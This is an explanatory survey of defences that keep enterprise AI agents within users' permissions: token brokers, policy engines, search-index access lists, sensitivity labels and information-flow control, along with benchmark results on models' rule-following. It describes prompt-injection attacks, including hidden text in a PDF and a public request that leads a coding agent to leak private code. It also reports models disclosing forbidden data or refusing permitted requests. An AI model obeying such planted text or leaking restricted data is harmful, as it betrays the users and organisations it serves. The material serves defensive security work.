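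Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with attacks planted in the data. Across 949 attacked cases, the share of successful attacks fell from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4 and from 45.6% to 5.1% with the older GPT-4o. The task completion rate barely changed during attacks, but without attacks it fell by 7.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.1 for GPT-4o. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the share of successful attacks on GPT-5.4 also fell to zero, but task completion under attack dropped from 73.0% to 65.4%.

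These results are good, but the conditions were favourable. Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand after reading the benchmark's tool descriptions and user tasks, and ran each test once. The bank's staff will make requests that nobody anticipated. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o used arguments that the policy didn't protect or fields that it hadn't labelled. Others were meant only to change the text of the answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent.

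### A broker between agents

*Delegation Without Trust* assumes that an attacker controls everything the model writes. Its authorization broker, a program between the agents and their tools, is designed to limit the damage.

Each agent first proves which program it is, using a credential separate from the user's. The analyst's login produces the first permission token. When an agent delegates part of the task, the broker issues a new, short-lived token that covers only that part and works only for the receiving agent. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token and logs the chain of agents that led to the call. If the bank revokes a token, the broker also refuses any tokens derived from it.

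In tests, the broker blocked all four attacks that succeeded against a default setup, in which every agent shared one broad credential and the model decided what to allow. The attacks involved exploiting a confused deputy, using a stolen token, gaining extra permissions, and taking over a helper agent. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its design, such as removing a restriction or using a token derived from a revoked one. It rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens, although any sound signature scheme should do the same.

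Another test measured how many of the 8,100 possible actions in a simulated system a compromised helper could reach. It could reach all of them with a shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker over 2,000 random scenarios, which matched the tasks it had received. The number depends on how narrowly those tasks are defined, but the limit doesn't grow as the organisation adds systems.

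In the only attack that worked, the attacker presented the victim agent's own identity along with its stolen token, and the design predicts that this would succeed. The tests involved no live model, so they show that the checks work but not that agents can still finish their tasks under them. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, and the code isn't public.

### Asking a policy engine

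When the assistant's request reaches the mail service, the enforcement point has to turn the bank's rules into a decision. It can send the question to a policy engine in four parts. The principal is the person or program asking, the action is what they want to do, the resource is what they want to do it to, and the context covers everything else, such as the time or the recipient. In Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed, the bank's rule could look like this:

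```
permit (
  principal in Role::"CreditAnalyst",
  action == Action::"EmailSummary",
  resource
) when {
  principal.clients.contains(resource.client) &&
  context.recipientIsInternal
};
```

This rule implements attribute-based access control by requiring that the client be on the analyst's list and that the recipient work at the bank. Cedar refuses anything that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it. Compliance could therefore ban emails about one client by adding a rule, without editing this one.

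The enforcement point should use the actual address to determine whether the recipient is internal, rather than rely on the model's output. Every route to the mail service also has to pass through the enforcement point, which developers often have to build themselves. *Delegation Without Trust* examined three common agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none confined an agent's tool calls by default.

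### Policies written for one request

The analyst asked the assistant to email one client summary to one colleague, but the bank's rule would let it send any of her client summaries to anyone at the bank. Nobody can write a new policy by hand for every request, so Conseca, a system described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), uses a language model to write one.

The policy-writing model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and information that the developer has chosen to trust, such as a list of email addresses. It doesn't receive the contents of emails or documents, where an attacker could hide instructions. The model writes limits on each tool, with human-readable reasons, and ordinary software enforces the limits. In one example, a user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy allows replies to work addresses if the subject contains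 "urgent", and forbids deleting anything.

In a test of 20 office tasks on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none with one that blocked all changes. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email asking the agent to forward security messages. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, which told the agent to carry out the requests in urgent emails. This is encouraging, but a test with one planted email provides very little evidence of security.

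If the analyst asks the assistant to do what her manager's email says, the policy-writing model can't predict which actions the email will require without reading it, and the email could be hostile. If the model doesn't read the email, its policy will allow too much or too little.

Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), also enforces privilege policies on tool calls with ordinary software. According to *Delegation Without Trust*, its permissions can only narrow unless the user approves otherwise. Suresh and Gao ran Progent on AgentDojo with policies generated by the agent's own model. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 68.0% of tasks without attacks and 59.6% under attack, compared with 78.4% and 74.9% for AgentCap, and Progent let more attacks through. They found that the generated policies often blocked legitimate calls because they allowed only the values the model had predicted. The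 comparison comes from a competing team. It also compares generated policies with handwritten ones, so it mostly shows the benefit of writing policies by hand.

At the bank, a generated policy should only narrow what the ordinary rules allow. The model that writes it has no authority to add a client to the analyst's list.

### Letting a model judge the calls

A second model could instead judge each tool call as the agent proposes it. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) compares this with a mixed design. In the mixed design, a model that sees only the user's request and reviewed tool descriptions writes a list of permissions before the task begins. For each sensitive argument, the list states whether the value must come from the request or from a particular tool's output. Fixed rules then check every call. A judging model reviews a call only when a permission is missing. If it grants one,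 the agent has to propose the call again, and the fixed rules recheck it.

The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B on a benchmark with attacks in tool results and in the agent's stored memory.

| Setup | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% | 1.0× |
| Model judges every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 3.6× |
| ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 1.8× |
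| ToolFence without argument checks | 24.0% | 45.0% | 1.7× |
| ToolFence without new permissions during the task | 4.8% | 35.8% | 1.5× |

Judging every call was nearly as secure as ToolFence but took twice as long. The argument checks account for nearly half of ToolFence's reduction in successful attacks. Without them, an attacker can redirect a call the user requested by changing only its recipient. The judge mainly lets the agent finish tasks that the first list of permissions didn't fully cover.

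On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against ToolFence with any of the four models that Li and colleagues tested. With Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced task completion when there were no attacks only slightly, from 66.3% to 64.3%. It was much less effective against the longer attacks in AgentLAB, a benchmark that spreads an attack across several records. There, 29.4% of attacks succeeded with Qwen3-max, compared with 76.3% without a defence. Li and colleagues explain that the malicious step can look like a necessary part of the work, so the judge may approve a permission that is too broad. The judge in these tests was GPT-4.1-mini, and a stronger model might make this mistake less often.

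### Permitted calls that the user didn't want

A valid token shows that a call is permitted, but not that the user wanted it. In another test, ToolFence's strictest setting allowed five of the 285 proposed calls that Li and colleagues had labelled unauthorised. All five came from one banking task in which the request gave the attacker's account as that of the user's new landlord. The check allowed the calls because the account number came from the request, which it accepts as a valid source.

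The same can happen at the bank even when every token is valid. Suppose the hidden text in the surveyor's PDF is an instruction to describe the shipping firm as close to default. The assistant opens the file the analyst named and sends one email to the colleague she chose. Each service checks the token correctly and accepts the call, even though the summary misrepresents the client.

The bank could ask her to approve the finished email before it goes out. But Li and colleagues warn that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, and an analyst who approves dozens of emails a day may not read this one closely enough to notice.

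## How data classifications decide what the model sees

In the example so far, the assistant opens a named loan file, and the file server checks the analyst's permission at that moment. Many company assistants also search documents to answer questions that no single file can, such as which of the analyst's clients own ships more than twenty years old. The application searches a copy of the bank's documents and adds the best-matching passages to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search has to leave out anything the analyst isn't allowed to read, because once a passage is in the prompt, keeping it out of the answer depends largely on the model.

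### Access lists in the search index

A search index stores the text of many documents, usually cut into short passages, for fast searching. It doesn't include the documents' permissions unless somebody copies them too. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes how its engineers copied the permissions for a customer with highly sensitive files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. Their program worked out who could open each document, including through permissions inherited from folders, and stored the list of users and groups with each passage. It recorded people by permanent ID numbers because names and email addresses can change.

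When the analyst searches, software compares her ID and groups with the list on each passage. According to Microsoft's documentation, the application sends her access token with the query to Azure AI Search, the company's search service for developers, which builds the filter itself. If the service can't check the permissions, for example because the staff directory is down, it returns an error instead of results.

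If the application doesn't send the user's token, the service returns only public documents. In two preview versions from 2025, it returned everything, so a single bug in an application could have exposed the whole index to any user. Microsoft changed this in November 2025.

The application could instead search with its own account and delete the forbidden passages afterwards. Microsoft's engineers advise against this because the sensitive text has already reached the application by then. It can also leave the analyst with too few results. If the application asks for the ten best passages and eight of them concern other teams' clients, she gets two, even if the index contains many more that she is allowed to read.

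### How long a removed permission keeps working

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Office apps such as Word and Outlook, can search outside systems through connectors, which copy data from those systems into Microsoft's index. Microsoft warns in its connector documentation that a permission change may take up to 24 hours to reach Copilot. The connector updates permissions only during a full crawl, when it rereads every item, and not during an incremental crawl, when it looks for recent changes.

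Suppose the bank's full crawl runs at 2:00 a.m. every day and takes very little time. If the manager takes the analyst off the shipping firm at 11:00 a.m., the analyst can still find the firm's documents through Copilot for 15 hours. A removal just after the crawl would take nearly 24 hours to have an effect, and one at a random time would take 12 hours on average. If the bank removes 20 permissions a day, the index contains about ten outdated permissions at any moment (20 a day × half a day).

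Microsoft's roadmap entry *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025) now lists more frequent permission updates as launched. It gives no new interval, so the bank should plan for a 24-hour delay until it has measured the delay on its own connections.

Developers who use Azure AI Search choose how often the index updates, from every five minutes to once a day. A five-minute schedule limits exposure to five minutes only for permissions set on the document itself. Microsoft's SharePoint documentation says the service does not automatically pick up changes to permissions that a document inherits from its site, library or folder. A bank would naturally set permissions on the client's folder. If those permissions changed, the index would keep the old list until an administrator ordered a refresh, with no limit on how long the documents could stay exposed.

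Groups partly solve this, because Azure AI Search looks up the user's group memberships at the time of each search. If the bank grants access to each client folder through a group, the manager can remove the analyst from that group, and her next search should leave out the files. Amazon Bedrock instead determines memberships from data it has already crawled, according to AWS's *Document-level access controls*, so its membership data can also be out of date.

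The bank can also avoid copying permissions. For companies that need SharePoint's full permission model, Microsoft recommends sending each search to SharePoint, which applies its current permissions and labels. This is probably the better choice for files like the default memo, though every search then depends on SharePoint being available. The customer in the engineers' account kept the copied lists and accepted a limited delay.

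### Sensitivity labels in Microsoft 365 Copilot

An access list determines who can open a document, but not what an assistant may do with its contents. Companies use sensitivity labels for that. In Microsoft's products, administrators define the labels in Purview, its compliance software, and decide what each one does. (The following describes the intended design; a fault in 2026 let Copilot use some labelled emails anyway.)

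A label can be just a name attached to a file, such as "confidential", in which case Copilot can use the file for anyone allowed to open it. Administrators can also set a label to encrypt the file and limit what each reader may do with it. They can, for example, withhold the right to extract, or copy content out of the file, which Cotton (2025), in *Compliance Meets AI*, describes as critical for Copilot's responses. If the analyst is allowed to view the memo but not extract from it, Copilot shouldn't summarise it for her. However, Copilot can still find such a file through its metadata and refer to it, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025).

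Administrators can go further with a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops Copilot from processing any file or email with a chosen label, whether or not the label encrypts it. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot then doesn't read the item's contents or use them in its answer, but the item may still appear among the citations. A citation normally shows the file's name, which can itself disclose sensitive information, as in "Shipping firm: high default risk".

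The rule originally covered only files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced an extension to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever a company stores them, and Topedia's *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot will soon cover additional storage locations* (2026) gave June 2026 as the expected completion date. Several gaps remain in the documented coverage:

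| Item | Effect of DLP rules |
|---|---|
| Labelled file | Copilot doesn't use the contents, but may cite the file |
| Labelled email | The same, if the sender sent it on or after 1 January 2025 |
| Calendar invitation | None |
| File uploaded with a prompt | DLP doesn't scan the contents for sensitive data |
| Text typed into a prompt | A separate rule can block prompts that contain, for example, card numbers |

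Changes to a rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. If the compliance department blocks a label at 11:00, Copilot may keep using files with that label until 15:00.

The rule is also too coarse for the loan file because it depends on the source's label and not on who will receive the result. If the bank blocks everything marked "confidential", the memo's estimate stays out of the email to the colleague, but the analyst can't use Copilot on the memo either, although she is entitled to read it.

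Label inheritance deals with part of this problem. When Copilot creates a document from labelled files, the new document gets whichever of their labels administrators have ranked highest. A Word summary of the unlabelled accounts and the confidential memo would therefore be labelled confidential.

A single ranking works less well when labels stand for different groups of people. Suppose only the credit team can open files marked "Confidential: Credit", only the lawyers can open files marked "Confidential: Legal", and the legal label ranks higher. A summary of two files, one of each kind, would get the legal label, so every lawyer at the bank could read it, including those with no right to see the credit file.

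### Information-flow control

Information-flow control avoids this by tracking the permitted readers themselves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents by attaching two labels to every piece of data. The confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data. The trust label, which the paper calls integrity, is "trusted" or "untrusted" and shows whether an outsider could have written or altered the data.

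Combined data takes the stricter label of each kind. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, then for a text *z* made from *x* and *y*

*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

where ∩ means the people who are in both sets. If *x* or *y* is untrusted, so is *z*. The text in the model's prompt follows the same rule, and since nobody can tell precisely which parts of a prompt affected the answer, whatever the model writes gets the labels of everything it has read.

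Software outside the model can make two checks before the agent sends anything. The reader check requires that every recipient be permitted to read the text. The trust check requires that nothing untrusted could have influenced the decision to send it.

At the bank, say that the analyst, her manager and her colleague may read the accounts and the valuation, but only the analyst and her manager may read the default memo. The valuation is untrusted because an outside surveyor wrote it. The results for an email to the colleague depend on what the assistant has read:

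| Documents read | Permitted readers | Trust | Reader check | Trust check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Analyst, manager, colleague | Trusted | Pass | Pass |
| Accounts, valuation | Analyst, manager, colleague | Untrusted | Pass | Fail |
| Accounts, memo | Analyst, manager | Trusted | Fail | Pass |
| All three | Analyst, manager | Untrusted | Fail | Fail |

The bank has to decide which checks an email must pass. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Microsoft, describes a policy in which either check is enough for tools that send data out. The policy assumes that if no untrusted text was present, the user meant to share the information. That makes sense for someone sharing her own files, but the analyst has no authority to show her colleague the memo. Because this policy could still let the assistant send him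 a summary of the accounts and the memo, the bank should always require the reader check.

With the reader check alone, the assistant could send the summary of the accounts and the valuation. Hidden text in the valuation might still make the assistant send an email the analyst didn't want, but only to people allowed to read its contents. Requiring both checks is safest but would block this ordinary summary.

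### When labels spread

That blocked summary shows the main drawback of information-flow control, which is that labels only become stricter as the agent reads more. Once the assistant opens the memo, everything it writes in the same conversation is limited to the analyst and her manager, even a note about lunch meant for the whole team. After a few hours of ordinary work, the agent may be unable to send anything without asking a person. Kolluri and colleagues report that earlier defences of this kind reduced the number of completed tasks on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

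Costa and colleagues designed an agent called FIDES to slow this spread. It hides any document whose labels are stricter than those of the conversation so far. For a summary of the accounts and the valuation, it could work like this:

1. The assistant opens both documents. The software shows the model the accounts, but stores the valuation in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
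2. The model asks a second, quarantined model to summarise the accounts and the valuation. The quarantined model has no tools, and its summary goes into another variable, which the software marks as untrusted.
3. The main model writes a call to the email tool, with the colleague as the recipient and the name of the second variable as the body.
4. The software inserts the summary and checks the labels before it runs the call.

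The main model never read the valuation, so the decision to send the email and the choice of recipient are both trusted. The policy can require both to be trusted while allowing an untrusted body, so the email goes out. Hidden text in the valuation could still distort the summary, but it couldn't change the recipient or trigger another email.

If the memo were hidden in a variable, the variable would keep the memo's list of readers, and so would any summary made from it. The reader check would still fail at the last step, so the colleague would not receive the memo's estimate. The assistant would have to leave out the memo or ask for approval.

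Some tasks can't work this way because the next step depends on what a document contains. If the analyst asks the assistant to do everything on a to-do list, the model has to know what is on the list. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no, or one of eight options. These answers contain one and three bits of information, too little to hold a hidden instruction, so a company can decide to treat them as trusted. Even a one-bit answer can still do harm, for example if the question is whether the ships are worth more than the loan.

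With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo. Without the policy checks, attacks succeeded against it as they did against the other designs, so hiding text is not enough to stop them. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic labelled agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. The extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3% when the checks were off.

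### Fewer approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the main benefit of labels is fewer requests for human approval, which counting completed tasks doesn't measure. Many agents ask a person to approve every consequential action, while an agent with labels needs to ask only when a check fails. Their agent, Prudentia, which builds on FIDES, gives the model a description of the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Prudentia also requires the model to give a reason before opening a hidden variable.

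Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a document, which marks it as trusted. If an email contains ten tasks and each needs a trusted action, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But if the user endorses the email without noticing a hidden instruction, the agent will trust that instruction too. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer a similar blanket release for confidential data, because whether someone may share private information depends too much on the situation.

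They tested four agents on AgentDojo with o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, a person approves every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and checks only | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). The approval counts are totals over all successfully completed tasks, averaged over five runs.

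Kolluri and colleagues counted the actions that failed a check and, instead of testing real people, assumed that a person would approve each one in a harmless task and stop each one in an attack. The second assumption is optimistic, because users readily accept permission prompts. Still, users should be more likely to read prompts carefully when there are fewer of them, so the direction of the result is probably right.

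Prudentia was also tested on WASP, a set of attacks on agents that use a web browser, with simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Across four models, between 14.6% and 61.1% of attacks diverted the basic agent from its task. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent in every case. However, the user's task was always to post a comment or upvote a post, which is easier than summarising a loan file because the agent never had to read the untrusted text.

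Costa and colleagues also mention limiting the spread by working out which messages influenced an answer and regenerating it from those alone. The new answer can have less strict labels. For instance, if the note about lunch didn't depend on the memo, the assistant could write it without the memo and send it to the whole team.

### Labels in working agents

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes prototypes for products including GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. MCP tools return labels in the protocol's metadata field. The agent's software keeps a running label for the conversation and attaches it to each new tool call. A policy engine then allows the call, refuses it or asks a person.

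The design addresses an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding agents. A stranger posts a request in a company's public code project that asks for details from its private one. An agent with access to both reads the request, fetches the private details and posts them publicly. With labels, the conversation is marked untrusted when the agent reads the request and private when it reads the private details. The policy forbids public posts from a conversation with both labels.

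Support in GitHub Copilot CLI is experimental and covers only some tools from GitHub's own server. For other servers, Microsoft offers a gateway that adds the labels. Developers who use it have to describe each tool's output, write a function that labels it, and choose or write a policy. Microsoft gives no measurements for these prototypes.

Labels can also be wrong at the source. GitHub's server marks everything in a private project as trusted, although an employee may have pasted in text from a stranger. The bank would make a similar mistake if it trusted every document in the loan file because the file is on an internal server. The surveyor's PDF would then pass the trust check.

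Even with correct labels, FIDES controls only the content an action passes on, not what someone can infer from the action itself. For example, the analyst might tell the assistant to email her colleague "please call me" if the memo puts the risk of default above 10%. The message contains nothing from the memo, but a colleague who knows about the instruction can infer from the email that the estimate is above 10%. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean blocking almost every outside message after the agent had read anything confidential.

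## Do models follow the permissions they are given?

The bank's prompt includes a rule that the assistant must not give confidential figures to colleagues who lack access to them. Unless other software checks the email, the default estimate stays private only if the model follows this rule. Several research groups have tested how often models follow such rules.

A model can get a permission wrong by giving out something the rules forbid, such as the memo's estimate (a wrongful disclosure), or by withholding something the rules allow, such as the accounts of the analyst's own client (a wrongful refusal). A useful test has to count both errors, because a model that refused every request would never disclose anything.

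### Permissions in made-up organisations

Sanyal and colleagues published OrgAccess, an early test of this kind, in 2025. Each question gives an employee's role and permissions, followed by a request. The model must decide whether to grant the request in full, in part or not at all. The questions come in three levels of difficulty.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on OrgAccess in two ways. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, it wrote a plan that listed the relevant permissions, and another call to the same model checked the plan against fixed rules for each of the three possible answers.

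They scored the answers with the F1 score, which combines two measures. For refusals, precision (*P*) is the share of the model's refusals that were correct, and recall (*R*) is the share of forbidden requests that it refused. Then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

and a perfect score is 1. The table gives the average F1 over the three possible answers, and the F1 for full access alone.

| Difficulty | Average, direct | Average, with check | Full access, direct | Full access, with check |
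|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.288 | 0.379 | 0.295 | 0.431 |
| Medium | 0.230 | 0.291 | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Hard | 0.195 | 0.253 | 0.000 | 0.075 |

When answering medium and hard questions directly, the model almost never recognised that an employee was entitled to everything they had asked for. Random guessing would average about 0.33 if the three answers were equally common, and the direct answers scored lower than that at every difficulty level. The prompt may be part of the problem, since only the check came with rules for when each answer applied. According to Klisura and colleagues, the larger GPT-4.1 also struggled on OrgAccess when several rules interacted. These models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

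### Permissions in a database

The right answer is easier to establish with databases. Klisura and colleagues used Spider and BIRD, two public collections of databases that come with questions in plain English. A model has to turn each question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. They added four roles to every database. One could read everything, one could read only some of the tables, one could read only certain columns of every table, and one could read very little. The prompt stated the permissions, and the model had to write the query or refuse.

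An ordinary program worked out the correct decision. If *Q* is the set of tables and columns that a query uses, and *A* is the set that the user may read, the user may run the query only if

*Q* ⊆ *A*

which means that everything in *Q* is also in *A*. In one example, a user could read employees' names and departments but not their salaries. Asked for average salaries, a model working alone wrote the forbidden query.

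The researchers also tried a two-step design. One model wrote the query without seeing the permissions, and GPT-4o-mini then checked the query against them. The table gives the F1 scores for refusals when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Model | Spider, alone | Spider, with checker | BIRD, alone | BIRD, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | 0.701 | 0.852 |
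| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.832 | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.851 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.633 | 0.839 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.552 | 0.816 |

The checker helped every model, and it helped the weakest most. The results also depended on which model did the checking. When Llama 3.1 or Mistral checked GPT-4o-mini's queries on Spider, the score fell from 0.877 to about 0.67, well below GPT-4o-mini's score without a checker.

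On Spider, GPT-4o-mini working alone had a precision of 0.912 and a recall of 0.708. Under Klisura and colleagues' definitions, this means about 9% of its refusals were wrong, and it allowed about 29% of the requests it should have refused. On BIRD, which has larger databases and longer policies, about 35% of its refusals were wrong, and it allowed about 24% of the requests it should have refused.

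The split between the two errors is less certain than this suggests. In a separate breakdown by policy length, the two-step design has a recall of 0.974 under long policies but a wrongful disclosure rate of 33%. These figures conflict if recall measures the share of forbidden requests refused, because the design would then wrongly permit only 2.6% of them. They would be consistent if precision and recall in that breakdown described permitted requests instead. In that case, the design should have refused nearly half of the requests it permitted under long policies.

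On either reading, the scores fell as the policies grew. GPT-4o-mini working alone with examples in its prompt scored 0.81 on short policies, which averaged about 2,700 characters, and 0.63 on long ones, which averaged about 22,700. The two-step design fell from 0.90 to 0.69. This supports putting only the current user's permissions in the prompt, rather than the whole bank's.

Small models such as Mistral sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query. Software that checks only for a refusal phrase would count such an answer as safe.

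A real database can check these permissions itself and refuse the query, so no bank needs a model for this job. The test is valuable because the right answer is certain, which is rarely true when a model summarises a loan file.

### Different answers for different departments

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* introduced MultiPer-Enterprise, a test closer to that kind of writing. Each of its 11,000 made-up questions has separate reference answers for human resources, finance, legal, sales, and research and development. A model should therefore answer a finance employee and a lawyer differently, and refusing is rarely enough.

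The researchers tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters, comparing a general prompt with one that stated each department's access rules. They scored disclosure by how often terms restricted to other departments appeared in the answers. Stating the rules reduced this score from 0.047 to 0.018 for Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.025 to 0.021 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.036 to 0.033 for Gemma 7B. The measure is crude because an answer can reveal a secret without using the restricted terms.

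The rules had a clearer effect on helpfulness. A judging model rated how well the answers met the user's permitted needs, and the scores rose from around 0.6 to between 0.76 and 0.84. The rules also reduced the success rate of users who falsely claimed another role from about 90% to about 29%. That is a large improvement, but a bank could hardly accept an access control with that failure rate.

### Many instructions with different ranks

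In these tests, the permissions were usually the only rules the models had to follow. The bank's prompt also contains instructions from compliance, the credit team and the email tool, some of which conflict. Zhang and colleagues proposed tagging each instruction with a privilege number and built ManyIH-Bench to test whether models follow these numbers.

It has 853 tasks. In 427 of them, the model solves a short programming problem while following 12 style instructions, such as whether to indent with two spaces, four spaces or a tab. Each instruction has its own rank, so there are up to 12 levels, and a task contains about ten conflicts on average. The other 426 tasks come from 46 kinds of working agent and have up to seven levels. In these tasks, on average, about 13 instructions apply and about seven are overruled.

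Zhang and colleagues tested ten models with both of their formats, ordinal (ranks) and scalar (scores). A model passes a task only if it follows every instruction that should prevail and any code it writes works.

| Model | Tasks passed, ranks | Tasks passed, scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.7% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.4% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.2% | 28.8% |
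| Kimi K2.5 | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 31.7% | 30.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.3% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 14.7% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1% | 3.4% |

A model passes a task only if it follows every instruction, so these percentages are lower than the models' success rates on single instructions. If a model followed each of 13 instructions 94% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would pass about 45% of the tasks (0.94¹³). The grading is also imperfect, but after a human check of the instructions and graders, Zhang and colleagues concluded that a score of at least about 80% is attainable.

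To measure the effect of more levels, they made three versions of the programming tasks, with six, eight and 12 levels but the same number of instructions to satisfy. Accuracy fell between the six-level and 12-level versions for all six models they tested, by 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 24.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the six-level version had no conflicts and the 12-level version had up to 11, so the drop reflects the number of conflicts as well as levels.

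More reasoning before the answer raised GPT-5.4's pass rate on the programming tasks from 15.5% with reasoning switched off to 60.9% at the high setting. It would also make every request slower and more expensive for the bank.

The results also depended on details that should make no difference. When the prompt used scores instead of ranks, GPT-5.4's result on the programming tasks fell by 8.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 8.0. In another test, the researchers changed each score by up to three without changing the order of the instructions. GPT-5.4's result changed between pass and fail on 16.4% of the tasks. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, but the bank should still retest the assistant after even a cosmetic change to the prompt.

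### One conflict at a time

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) found much higher scores in *IH-BENCHMARK*. They work for HiddenLayer, a security vendor with a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable. This makes the near-perfect results of the best models more convincing and the poor results of other models less convincing.

Their benchmark has 2,323 scenarios with a conflict and 365 without one. In some conflicts, the user asks for something that the system message forbids. In the others, the result of a tool call contains an instruction that the user never gave. Some scenarios test whether the model will disclose another customer's support ticket, buy a product without permission or add an emoji to its answer. The researchers ran each scenario five times on 32 model configurations, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately.

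Average compliance was 84.6% when the system message conflicted with the user and 69.6% when the user conflicted with a tool result. Overall scores, which weight both kinds of conflict equally, ranged from 97.8% for GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning to 32.9% for Qwen 3 235B-A22B.

| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5% | 97.0% |
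| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

A bank that chose Grok 4.20 for its obedience to company rules could therefore be badly exposed to hidden text in a surveyor's PDF.

The type of rule mattered too. When a user challenged the rules, models followed limits on a tool's inputs 91.5% of the time, but a ban on calling any tool only 53.2%. The bank's rule about email recipients limits a tool's input, so it is the type that models followed more often. When the challenge came from a tool result, models protected information in 80.3% of cases but kept to the required format and language in only 49.8%.

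Warnings improved compliance, but much more for some models than for others. A sentence telling the model to ignore attempts to override the system message raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% for direct requests. For tool results, a detailed warning about prompt injection raised it from 63.4% to 76.2%. With that warning, Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Nova 2 Lite rose only from 31.6% to 35.2%. The average improvement is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much a warning will help the bank's own model.

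The benchmark provides less evidence on wrongful refusal. In the scenarios with no conflict, models behaved correctly 96.6% of the time with direct requests and 98.3% with tool results. McCauley and colleagues also reviewed 10,000 answers that had resisted an instruction in a tool result. A judging model rated 79.0% of them as completing the user's task and another 16.8% as largely completing it, so most models weren't passing simply by refusing to work.

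### Why the two benchmarks disagree

ManyIH-Bench and IH-Benchmark measure quite different skills. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% of the tasks in ManyIH-Bench and 97.8% of the scenarios in IH-Benchmark, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2% and 96.5%.

IH-Benchmark tests whether a model protects one requirement from one conflicting instruction. The message roles determine which side should win, and developers have trained their models to rank those roles. ManyIH-Bench puts all the conflicting instructions in the same message, so the model can't use roles to rank them. It has to apply a ranking it has never seen before to about ten conflicts and resolve them all correctly, and even a single mistake about quotation marks counts as a failure. IH-Benchmark also gives credit for a refusal if the requirement was a prohibition, while ManyIH-Bench requires finished work.

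The analyst's request to email client material to a private address resembles a scenario in IH-Benchmark, because one developer instruction conflicts with one user instruction. A current frontier model would probably refuse the request. ManyIH-Bench is a better guide to what happens when the bank keeps adding instructions from different departments and expects the model to resolve the conflicts between them. The bank can avoid much of that difficulty by resolving the conflicts before it writes the prompt. If compliance always overrules the credit team on confidential figures, the application can leave out the credit team's instruction whenever a request involves a confidential document.

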